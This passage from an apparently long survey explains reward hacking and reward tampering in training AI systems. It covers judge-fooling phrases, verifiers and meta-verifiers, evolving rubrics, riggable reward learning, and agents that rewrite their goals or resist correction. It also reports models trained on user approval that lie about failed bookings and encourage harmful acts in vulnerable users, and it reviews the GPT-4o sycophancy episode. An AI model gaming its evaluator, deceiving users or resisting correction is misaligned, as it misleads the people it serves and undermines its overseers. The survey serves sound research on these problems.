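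Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write things like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the policy found wrong solutions that most of them marked correct.

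Rentschler and Roberts then put the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable. When they did this for only 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly.

The policy never sees which problems come with a true answer, so it can't limit its exploits to the ones that don't. Using the logarithm of the evaluator's probability as the reward probably helps too. On an unchecked problem, the evaluator might give two persuasive solutions probabilities of 99% and 90%, and their rewards then differ by 0.1. On a checked problem, it might give a correct solution 99% and a wrong one 0.1%, a difference of 6.9. The training algorithm doesn't rescale rewards to even out these differences, so the checked problem pushes the policy about 70 times as hard. If the reward were the probability itself, the ratio would be about 11, and checking 1% of problems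 might not be enough. Rentschler and Roberts offer a different explanation, that the true answers anchor the evaluator's notion of correctness. They ran this test only on grade-school mathematics.

### Rules as part of the reward

Designers can also add the result of a rule-based check to the reward. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. A language model scored each prediction on five qualities, for a total of 5 to 25 points. For some of the data, a program also checked the prediction and gave it either 0 or 25. The team combined the language model's score and the program's at a ratio of 9 to 1.

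The policy learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because this raised the judge's scores. The team describes the rule as a stable anchor against such exploits. But the team also required the judge to score predictable content by exact match and showed it only the prediction, without the policy's reasoning, so the rule's contribution is hard to isolate.

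If the 9 to 1 ratio is a weighting, the rule is a fairly weak check. A correct prediction earns 2.5 points from the program, while praise that raises the judge's score by 3 points adds 2.7, so a wrong prediction with that praise can still score higher than a correct one without it.

A stricter option is to make the check a condition for any reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a method called StitchCUDA, which pairs a judge's score with the result of running the code. Code that the judge rates highly but that doesn't work earns no net reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a program checks the parts of each response it can, such as an option letter or a time, and a language model judges the rest.

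### Critics in large systems

When Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a large model released in July 2025, it used tasks with verifiable results to update the evaluator. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, the model acted as its own critic and compared pairs of its responses against written criteria. The critic first learned from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating it on the policy's latest attempts at the verifiable tasks, hoping that better judgement there would also improve its judgement of essays and advice.

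Some of the written criteria target known exploits, for example by forbidding the model to open with praise for the user or to explain why its own answer is good. These criteria can also favour confident answers to questions that call for doubt. Checks on mathematics and code wouldn't reveal this side effect, because they don't measure tone.

#### Checking the checker

A final answer can be right even if the reasoning is wrong, and many proofs have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a *verifier*, a model that lists the problems in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs.

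The verifier could still earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaw. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the team used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became the product of its scoring accuracy and the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing a flaw now reduced the reward. The meta-verifier's average grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. Because the verifier had been trained partly on the meta-verifier's grades, independent graders might have found a smaller gain.

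As the policy's proofs improved, their errors became harder to find and human labels more expensive. The team automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a problem, and a majority of its reviews decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses are valid, the proof gets that lowest score. If no analysis finds a valid problem, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or out of the dataset.

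Repeating the analysis helps when the verifier detects a flaw only occasionally. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding it, 16 analyses find it at least once 97% of the time. If the verifier can't detect the flaw at all, the proof gets a label of 1 however many analyses are run, and training on that label teaches the next verifier to treat such proofs as sound.

In the last two rounds, automated labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao, Luo and colleagues report that in quality checks, the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Experts also graded the best finished proofs, which earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These results suggest that two rounds without new human labels did no serious harm, but they don't show how many more rounds would be safe.

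Training with the verifier also taught the policy to assess its own work. The policy wrote a proof and then assessed it, with 76% of the reward based on the proof and 24% on the assessment. If the proof has a fatal error, the policy can still earn 0.24 by reporting it, but earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect. Before this training, the policy tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

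*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends the use of one model as both policy and judge to tasks that are hard to verify. The model scores responses against rubrics, and training improves its judging and writing together. The paper describes the resulting scores as highly robust. However, the policy and judge share parameters, and Zhu and colleagues found that bad labels could start a decline in this arrangement.

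### Rubrics that evolve

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a particular request. A judge model scores a response on each criterion, and the weighted total is the reward. Designers can update a rubric without retraining the judge, and they can read each change before accepting it.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used evolving rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. Before training, another model read search results for each question and wrote criteria that stayed in place throughout. At every training step, that same model compared the policy's latest responses and added new criteria. Some rewarded useful information that the policy had just found, and others penalised exploits, such as copying text verbatim from a source to improve the citation score. A program dropped any new criterion on which all the responses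 scored the same, and kept those on which scores varied most.

This selection favours criteria that separate the current responses, and these may not be the most important criteria. If the help-desk assistant only ever apologises, every reply fails the criterion "gives the correct refund date", so the program would drop that criterion. If the criterion were permanent, it would remain and reward the first reply that gave the correct date.

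Without the evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. In a separate comparison of fixed rubrics, those written with search results scored 56.7, compared with 55.6 for those written from a model's memory. The evaluator didn't need to be much stronger than the policy. When the policy's starting model wrote the criteria and judged the responses, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning still gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT-4.1 models filled those roles.

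Several methods differ in what they allow to change. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains both the policy and the model that writes the rubrics in every training step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer on pairs of responses that the current rubric failed to separate, but freezes the judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria when the policy makes errors, while preserving what the initial rubric was meant to require. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) requires each new criterion to describe something that successful runs do and failed runs rarely do. This is a better test than checking only that scores on the criterion vary, because it ties the criterion to results.

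*SkillCoach* (2026) ties updates most directly to an outside check. A program accepts a revised rubric only if the score from automatic tests doesn't fall and the evidence behind the judge's verdicts improves. The judge can't alter the test results. Like a trust region, this method restricts updates, but it uses an outside standard to limit which ones take effect instead of how large they are.

*RubricArmor* (2026) objects to evolving rubrics in general because they respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced. The policy may have trained on an exploit for many steps by the time a new criterion penalises it. RubricArmor instead simulates exploits and repairs the rubric before training. This protects only against the exploits that the simulation finds, so designers might still want the rubric to evolve later.

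### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

An evaluator that stays accurate on sums might still go wrong on essays. Suppose the help-desk evaluator gives a reply extra credit of

$$w\,c + u\,c\,z$$

where $c$ measures how confident the reply sounds, and $z$ is 0 for requests with a checkable answer and 1 for all others. Confidence is worth $w$ per unit on checkable requests and $w+u$ on the rest. Checks on refund amounts can reveal that confidence deserves no credit and bring $w$ down to 0, but they carry no information about $u$. If the evaluator had the same bias everywhere, $u$ is 0 and the correction carries over completely. If flawed feedback on the other requests has pushed $u$ to 0.3, that bias survives any number of refund checks.

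A neural network has no such simple coefficients, but it can distinguish a refund calculation from a letter of condolence. The policy can too, so it could behave well on refund calculations and exploit the evaluator on condolence letters. In the experiment with 1% true answers, all the problems were of the same kind and the policy couldn't tell which ones would be checked. The experiment's success is therefore weak evidence that checks confined to one type of task would work.

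Rentschler and Roberts provide some evidence that combining checks with a learned evaluator can help beyond the checked tasks. They trained a model on 1,600 reading-comprehension questions, in one run rewarding only exact matches with the known answers. In another run, the reward also included the evaluator's verdict on whether the passage supported the answer. On a separate benchmark whose passages contradict common knowledge, the model trained with the evaluator followed the passage 70.4% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the model trained without it. However, it did worse on new questions from the training datasets, at 57.0% compared with 62.1%. The benchmark sample had only 300 questions, so chance could account for several points of the gain. The result also measures the trained model's behaviour, not the evaluator's accuracy.

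Kimi K2 did well on open-ended tasks, with an 85% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. But that result reflects the whole training process, so we can't tell from it how much the critic's updates on verifiable tasks contributed.

The clearest evidence against transfer comes from within mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues observe that models trained to reach correct final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious logical flaws. Their verifier became reliable only after experts labelled proofs. If training on answers doesn't teach a model to check proofs, there is little reason to expect it to teach a model to judge advice.

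Rentschler and Roberts found a similar gap between answers and reasoning. They gave models the correct answer along with each problem during training, then supplied a random answer at test time. Models rewarded for reaching the correct answer mostly argued for whatever answer they received, because the check on answers had rewarded rationalising as much as reasoning. A model rewarded for solutions that followed logically from the question solved over 80% of the problems correctly despite the false hint.

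Transfer from short questions to long reports also failed for the policy in *DR Tulu*. Leaving long reports out of the initial stage of training on examples, and keeping only short questions with checkable answers, substantially lowered the quality of the model's reports. Transfer worked better in the other direction, with later reinforcement learning on long reports alone raising average accuracy on short questions from 58.0% to 61.3%.

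Designers can test whether an evaluator's training transfers to a new domain by choosing one where the answers are known but hidden from the evaluator. They could update it with checks on mathematics and track how accurately it judges code, without ever training it on the code's test results. Essays are less like mathematics than code is, so if accuracy on code falls as the policy improves, the evaluator's verdicts on essays deserve even less trust. Stable accuracy on code would be encouraging but would not show that its verdicts on essays are reliable.

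Alternatively, the evaluator can be tied to data from the uncheckable tasks themselves. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) alternates between training a rubric writer and a judge, and rewards both when the judge's verdict matches the preference recorded in a dataset. This doesn't require transfer from mathematics, but any bias in the recorded preferences also biases the check.

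## Stopping the agent from steering what its reward becomes

Feedback can also be biased because the agent helped choose it. Suppose the help-desk assistant decides which customers receive a survey, and each completed survey moves the apology's score up or down by 0.05. Half the customers like apologies and half don't. If the assistant picks customers at random, the changes mostly cancel, and after 100 surveys the score has typically moved by about 0.5. If it picks only customers who like apologies, the score rises by 5. A limit on the size of each change allows both outcomes. A cap on the total change would still hold, but the agent could move the score all the way to the cap in the direction that suits it.

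An agent has a reason to steer what its reward becomes only if its training gives it credit for the result. In ordinary RLHF, the designers refit the reward model only after the policy has trained, so training doesn't reward the policy for making the next reward model more favourable to it. The incentive appears when an agent learns its reward and maximises it during the same run.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

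*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses such agents through the example of a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career the parent names. Let $R_B$ be the reward function that values banking and $R_D$ the one that values medicine. Banking is easier, so a child who ends up with $R_B$ gets a reward of 10, and a child who ends up with $R_D$ gets a reward of 1.

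Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother leads to 10 points and asking the father leads to 1, so a child who maximises reward asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer and has chosen what to value by choosing whom to ask.

To state this generally, let $h$ be the full record of a run, with every action and observation. A reward-learning process is a rule that gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h)$, and $e(h)$ is the resulting average reward function. The process is *unriggable* if

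$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,e(h) \;\text{ is the same for every policy } \pi, \qquad e(h) = \sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

and if the same holds from any later point in the run. Otherwise it is *riggable*. With the disagreeing parents, the sum is $R_B$ for a policy that asks the mother and $R_D$ for one that asks the father, so the process is riggable.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles which reward function is right, and the agent's observations only help it work out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities $P(R\mid\mu)$ for each possible environment $\mu$ such that

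$$P(R\mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree but the child doesn't know what they agree on. Asking either parent then reveals the same fact. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because averaging the right-hand side over all histories gives $\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)P(\mu)$, which doesn't depend on the policy.

An unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability. The average reward function is $(R_B+R_D)/2$ whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets $R_B$ by asking her and $R_D$ by asking him. No fact about that world determines the right career, so the process is influenceable.

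### Losing at chess on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess game to show why the gap between the two definitions matters. A coin flip decides which side the agent plays. If it plays white, it gets a point when white wins, and if it plays black, it gets a point when black wins. Before the flip, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of applying, so the process is unriggable. The agent should press the switch anyway, because it then earns its point by losing, which is much easier than winning.

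Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history. In the example of the independent parents, suppose the right reward function is $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ if both would say "banker" and $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ if they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, so the average reward function is $R_B$.

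Two processes with the same averages have the same best policies. The theorem covers the chess game, so some uninfluenceable process also makes an agent lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from changing what it should value, but designers must still connect environments to sensible reward functions.

Riggable processes can lead to wasteful behaviour. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point. Under $R_B$, asking her yields 9 points and asking the father yields 10. Under $R_D$, asking her yields 0 and asking him yields 1. Asking the father is better under both reward functions, yet a child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" asks the mother, because that yields 9 points instead of 1. The best policy for an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way, but every riggable process leads to such a loss under some relabelling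 of its reward functions.

### What the agent would have learned otherwise

One remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise the reward described in a note that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent then has an incentive to write the note itself. Telling it to maximise the reward that someone would have described had nobody switched the agent on removes this incentive, because forging a note can't change what that person would have written.

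To apply this to any learning process, the designers choose a fixed default policy $\pi_0$ and define the right reward function as the one the process would have learned under that policy:

$$P(R\mid\mu) = \sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

The result depends only on the environment, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father nearby and the mother further away. Each move costs 0.1 points. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward function is an equal mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table shows each agent's learned behavior or reward. Results that required training are averaged over 1,000 runs.

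| What the parents would say | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent's correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
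| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to collect an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids both parents because either answer would replace a mixed reward function with one that is hard to satisfy. The counterfactual agent makes neither mistake. But its advantage depends on the default policy, because the experiment scores every agent by the mother's answer, and a designer who trusted the father would need a different default.

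The remedy also requires a lot of work in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues expect a learning process to be riggable almost always if people can modify it while it runs. Designers would also have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent can't satisfy the definitions in an unintended way.

### Agents that rewrite their own goals

An agent that can edit its own program might skip the learning process and install a reward function that is easier to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The program can type a command instead of a move to make its utility function, which serves here as the reward function, return 1 in every situation.

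Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates plans:

| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how editing itself will change its actions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Not necessarily | Rewrites the function to return 1 |
| Ignorant | The current one | No | Is indifferent to editing itself and may do damage by accident |
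| Realistic | The current one | Yes | Makes only edits that preserve its performance |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function for the same reason that a model rewarded by its own grades always gives itself a 1. The realistic agent foresees that if it made its utility constant, it would stop trying to win at chess. Winning scores highly under its current utility function, so it leaves the function alone. The proof holds even if the agent can make any edit at any time, but it doesn't cover tampering with the chess program that reports the result.

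For the same reason, the realistic agent has a motive to resist correction. If the designers made a mistake in the original function and want to replace it, the agent judges the replacement by the mistaken function and finds it worse. A household robot wrongly rewarded for standing still would, by this logic, try to stop the designers from correcting its reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning works by changing the utility function, the agent may even want to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

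### Evidence the agent can falsify

A companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), treats rewards as evidence about an unknown true utility function. This lets the agent learn, but also lets it falsify the evidence.

For example, a chess agent considers two utility functions. The first has probability 2/3 and assigns −1 to losing, and the second has probability 1/3 and assigns +1 to losing. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to always report a reward of 1, it becomes certain that the second function is right, because only that function gives a loss that reward. It therefore expects a value of 1 from losing, compared with 0 from the neutral position.

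Everitt and Hutter's remedy permits an action only if the agent's model of the world and its beliefs about the utility function assign the same probability to each reward. With the fixed sensor, the model gives a reward of 1 a probability of 100%, while the beliefs give it 1/3, so the rule forbids the action. The agent may lose honestly, but the value of doing so is $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$, so it prefers the neutral position.

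Under this rule, choosing an action never changes the agent's average belief about the utility function, although the observation that follows can. Deciding to open a fridge shouldn't make someone more confident that it contains milk, but seeing milk should. Designers also don't have to list the ways the agent could tamper with a sensor.

In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. The constrained agent worked out its initial beliefs from two states known to have accurate sensors, and under most settings the rule then permitted only states with accurate sensors. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and the paper leaves extending it to longer tasks as an open problem. The rule removes only the agent's incentive to tamper, so accidents and tampering by other people remain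 possible.

### Designs that accept correction

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first released in 2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues look for agents that neither seek nor resist changes to their reward. They use "reward tampering" to mean inappropriate influence on feedback as well as interference with code and sensors.

In one example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

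| Design | Behaviour in the grid | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Makes both objects rewarding and collects both | Tampers with its reward |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds | Neither prepares for changes nor protects the function from accidents |
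| Learns the true reward from the user's feedback | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds | May dismiss a valid correction if its assumptions about feedback are wrong |
| Uses the reward the user would have set under a safe default policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | May ignore a correction that the default policy would not have prompted |

The second and third designs correspond to the realistic and ignorant agents of 2016. They differ in what they assume about their own future actions. An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function plans as if it will pursue its current goal forever. It therefore has no reason to prevent a correction, because it plans as if the correction will not affect what it does. The drawback is inconsistent behaviour. The agent may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and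 then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds.

The designs that learn can prepare for several possible goals, and may therefore avoid actions that would be hard to undo. They also have an incentive to find out what the user wants, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might do this by forcefully interrogating the user. To combine the advantages, they suggest an agent that learns its reward but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with a fixed reward function, and the agent has no reason to prevent this.

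These results depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The proofs show only that an incentive is absent under the stated assumptions, and Everitt and colleagues describe building practical algorithms from these designs as the next step. Among existing algorithms, some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions the agent will actually take, may naturally plan for changes to the reward, while Q-learning, which assumes the best action at every later step, may ignore them.

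### When the agent can change people

In all these designs, the correct reward ultimately comes from a person, and a capable agent may be able to change what that person wants. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing a design by asking whether the agent could raise its expected reward by pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains. If it could, the design is flawed, even if the agent's only job is to find the 9s in a set of handwritten digits.

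*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. In its main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and scores the first one $-100$, but seeing it changes him, and he scores each later one $100$. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time, it should influence him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, since the total is then at least $-100+100+100 = 100$.

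Freezing Bob's initial preferences fixes this case but causes problems in others. If Bob already believes the theories when the designers learn his reward function, the system keeps him believing them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Retraining on fresh judgements may not help, because Bob now asks for more of the same. Frozen preferences can also lead a system to change someone against their later wishes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new standards.

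The counterfactual approach would use the preferences people would have had without the system. In Derek's case these are his original preferences, so the system still makes him a poet. The approach also rules out improvements in a person's judgement that the system could bring about, and those improvements may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

Planning fewer steps ahead removes some incentives and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, but it has an incentive to show him clickbait, which attracts his attention now and reduces his trust later. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

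Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful in some settings. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about prefers that policy to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, it allows the system only to do nothing. The analysis assumes that the designers know every version's preferences exactly, so better measurement alone won't solve the problem, and someone has to decide which changes in a person are legitimate.

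### Training on users' approval

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates the incentives with worked examples. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a real training method produces strategies of this kind. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model held new conversations and was trained on the latest ratings.

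Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated honest reports badly. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted approval. In another test, users were unsure whether to do something harmful. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated later replies more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. This last case is influence in the strict sense, because the model changes its later feedback. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic. In the therapy and booking cases, the model exploited ratings that were already flawed.

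In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Average satisfaction is a poor safeguard because harm to one user in 50 barely affects it.

Two attempted fixes worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter missed this because nothing in the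 conversation was plainly false.

The users were simulated, and real people may be harder to fool or may notice a missing booking sooner. Paid raters should also be harder to target than users, because the model normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its response. But similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to 10 steps, where theory predicts more manipulation, but the training was too unstable to show an increase.

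### What caused the GPT-4o episode

OpenAI added users' approval to the reward it used to train an update to GPT-4o, a widely used chatbot model. The updated model was sycophantic and validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began a full rollback on Monday.

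*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Besides the new reward signal, it listed changes to memory and the use of fresher data as possible contributors, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The account includes no results from removing the changes one at a time, so the popular claim that thumbs-up ratings caused the problem is more definite than OpenAI's own explanation.

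OpenAI's checks had the same weakness as the new reward signal. Its trial with a small group of users measured their ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that flattered users to win their approval would do well in both training and testing. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The company overrode its expert testers' doubts because the trial users liked the model. It later said that behavioural problems could block a release even after good results from user trials, and it planned an optional early test for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

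OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers including any thumbs-up data risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The experiments with simulated users support Lowe's concern. They also suggest that a thumbs-down isn't a safe signal, since bad ratings for honest error reports helped teach the booking model to lie.

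### Later tests with real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, published in May 2025, describes a similar experiment with a chatbot in public use. A reward model predicted how likely users were to react to a message with "Love", and the researchers gave this prediction either moderate or heavy weight in training. They compared both versions with a baseline, using at least a million prompts for each. Users gave more Love reactions as the weight increased, especially in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the heavily weighted version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, which the paper identifies as reward hacking. The researchers could see this exploit in the messages. A change in what users wanted from a companion would have been much harder to spot, and it would have looked like an improvement if it raised the rate of Love reactions.

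*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender in full public use, takes a more favourable view of user feedback. It argues that users' own signals reflect their real preferences, so training on them leads to less reward hacking than training on a learned reward model. In a live comparison, training on those signals increased time spent in the app by 0.299% and watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.269% and 0.537% for training on the reward model. Using real reactions removes the errors a reward model makes when it predicts them, but not the incentive in Bob's case, where every reaction is genuine and the system gains reward by changing the person who reacts. Time spent in the app would rise whether the recommender had served people's tastes better or had changed them.

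## How capable the overseer must be

An *overseer* supplies corrections to a reward or decides which updates take effect. It can be a person, a model or a program. Researchers disagree about whether the overseer must become more capable as policies do.

The overseer arguably must be about as capable as the policy to recognise bad updates, which are those that would reward some exploit. Suppose the help-desk designers propose a sensible-looking update that gives extra credit for replies that cite the company's refund rules by clause number. A capable policy may discover that an invented clause earns the same credit as a real one. To reject the update, the overseer has to foresee this trick or recognise it when the policy uses it. If the policy can find tricks that the overseer can't recognise, the overseer will approve updates that reward them.

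The argument requires only that the overseer recognise every exploit that an update would reward and the policy could find. For example, a clerk with the rulebook can spot a clause the policy invented, even if the clerk writes less well than the policy. An overseer with exactly the policy's abilities might not know the rulebook either, and so miss the invented clause.

### How search wears down a weak overseer

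A policy in training gets many attempts, and this is what makes a small weakness serious. Suppose the overseer misses each exploit independently with a probability of 5%. If the policy tries 50 different exploits, the chance that the overseer accepts at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Cutting the overseer's miss rate to 1% only raises the number of attempts needed for the same chance of accepting an exploit from 50 to about 255. To keep the chance of accepting any exploit over 50 attempts at 5%, the overseer could miss only about one exploit in 1,000.

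Real training runs involve far more attempts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies that wrote 64 answers per step, or 9,600 over 150 steps. If each answer were a new exploit, the overseer could miss no more than about one in 187,000.

Misses are unlikely to be independent, though. If the overseer has a 5% chance of missing all 50 exploits and otherwise catches every one, the chance that it accepts any of them stays at 5%. But the policy needs to succeed only once, because training then makes the accepted exploit more common. The average miss rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of the miss rate afterwards.

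### Where the corrections come from

A reward model learns its judgements from a labeller, which can be much more capable than the reward model itself. In the iterated RLHF experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the reward models were less than half the size of the policy, but their labels came from a model about 17 times the size of the policy. The study therefore shows that a small reward model can learn a strong labeller's corrections, but not that a weak labeller's corrections would have worked.

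The overseer's size also matters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on labels from a 32-billion-parameter model, then used them to train story-writing policies. When the policy had 4 billion parameters, judges larger than the policy gave better results than a judge of the same size, at least among judges that answered without reasoning first.

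The results also show that it is hard to tell which judge is more capable. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of story pairs, but judges that answered directly produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy's rating peaked at 961 with the direct judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501 by step 460. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the lower ratings.

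All these judges learned from a stronger model. Most simulations of reward learning use one too, because researchers need a labeller whose labels they can treat as correct. To test whether a weak overseer's corrections are enough, researchers need to use corrections from a weak overseer.

### Checking an answer and producing one

The most common reply to the parity argument is that checking work is easier than producing it. For example, a customer can confirm that a refund arrived without knowing how to run the payment system.

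Rentschler and Roberts found some support for this in experiments on grade-school mathematics. Changing the evaluator affected accuracy less than changing the policy, the model that wrote the solutions, even though the evaluators ranged from 1.5 billion parameters to much larger. But under two of the evaluators, accuracy peaked and then declined, as checking was easy enough at first but became harder once the policy had trained against the evaluator.

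Wang tested the capability gap more systematically, with policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and eight different judges. Each judge saw a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. None of the judges learned during training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted. The table shows eight of the twelve pairings, and its late acceptance figures come from steps 101 to 150.

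| Policy | Judge | Judge's size relative to policy | Wrong answers accepted, early → late | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.1 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.3 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
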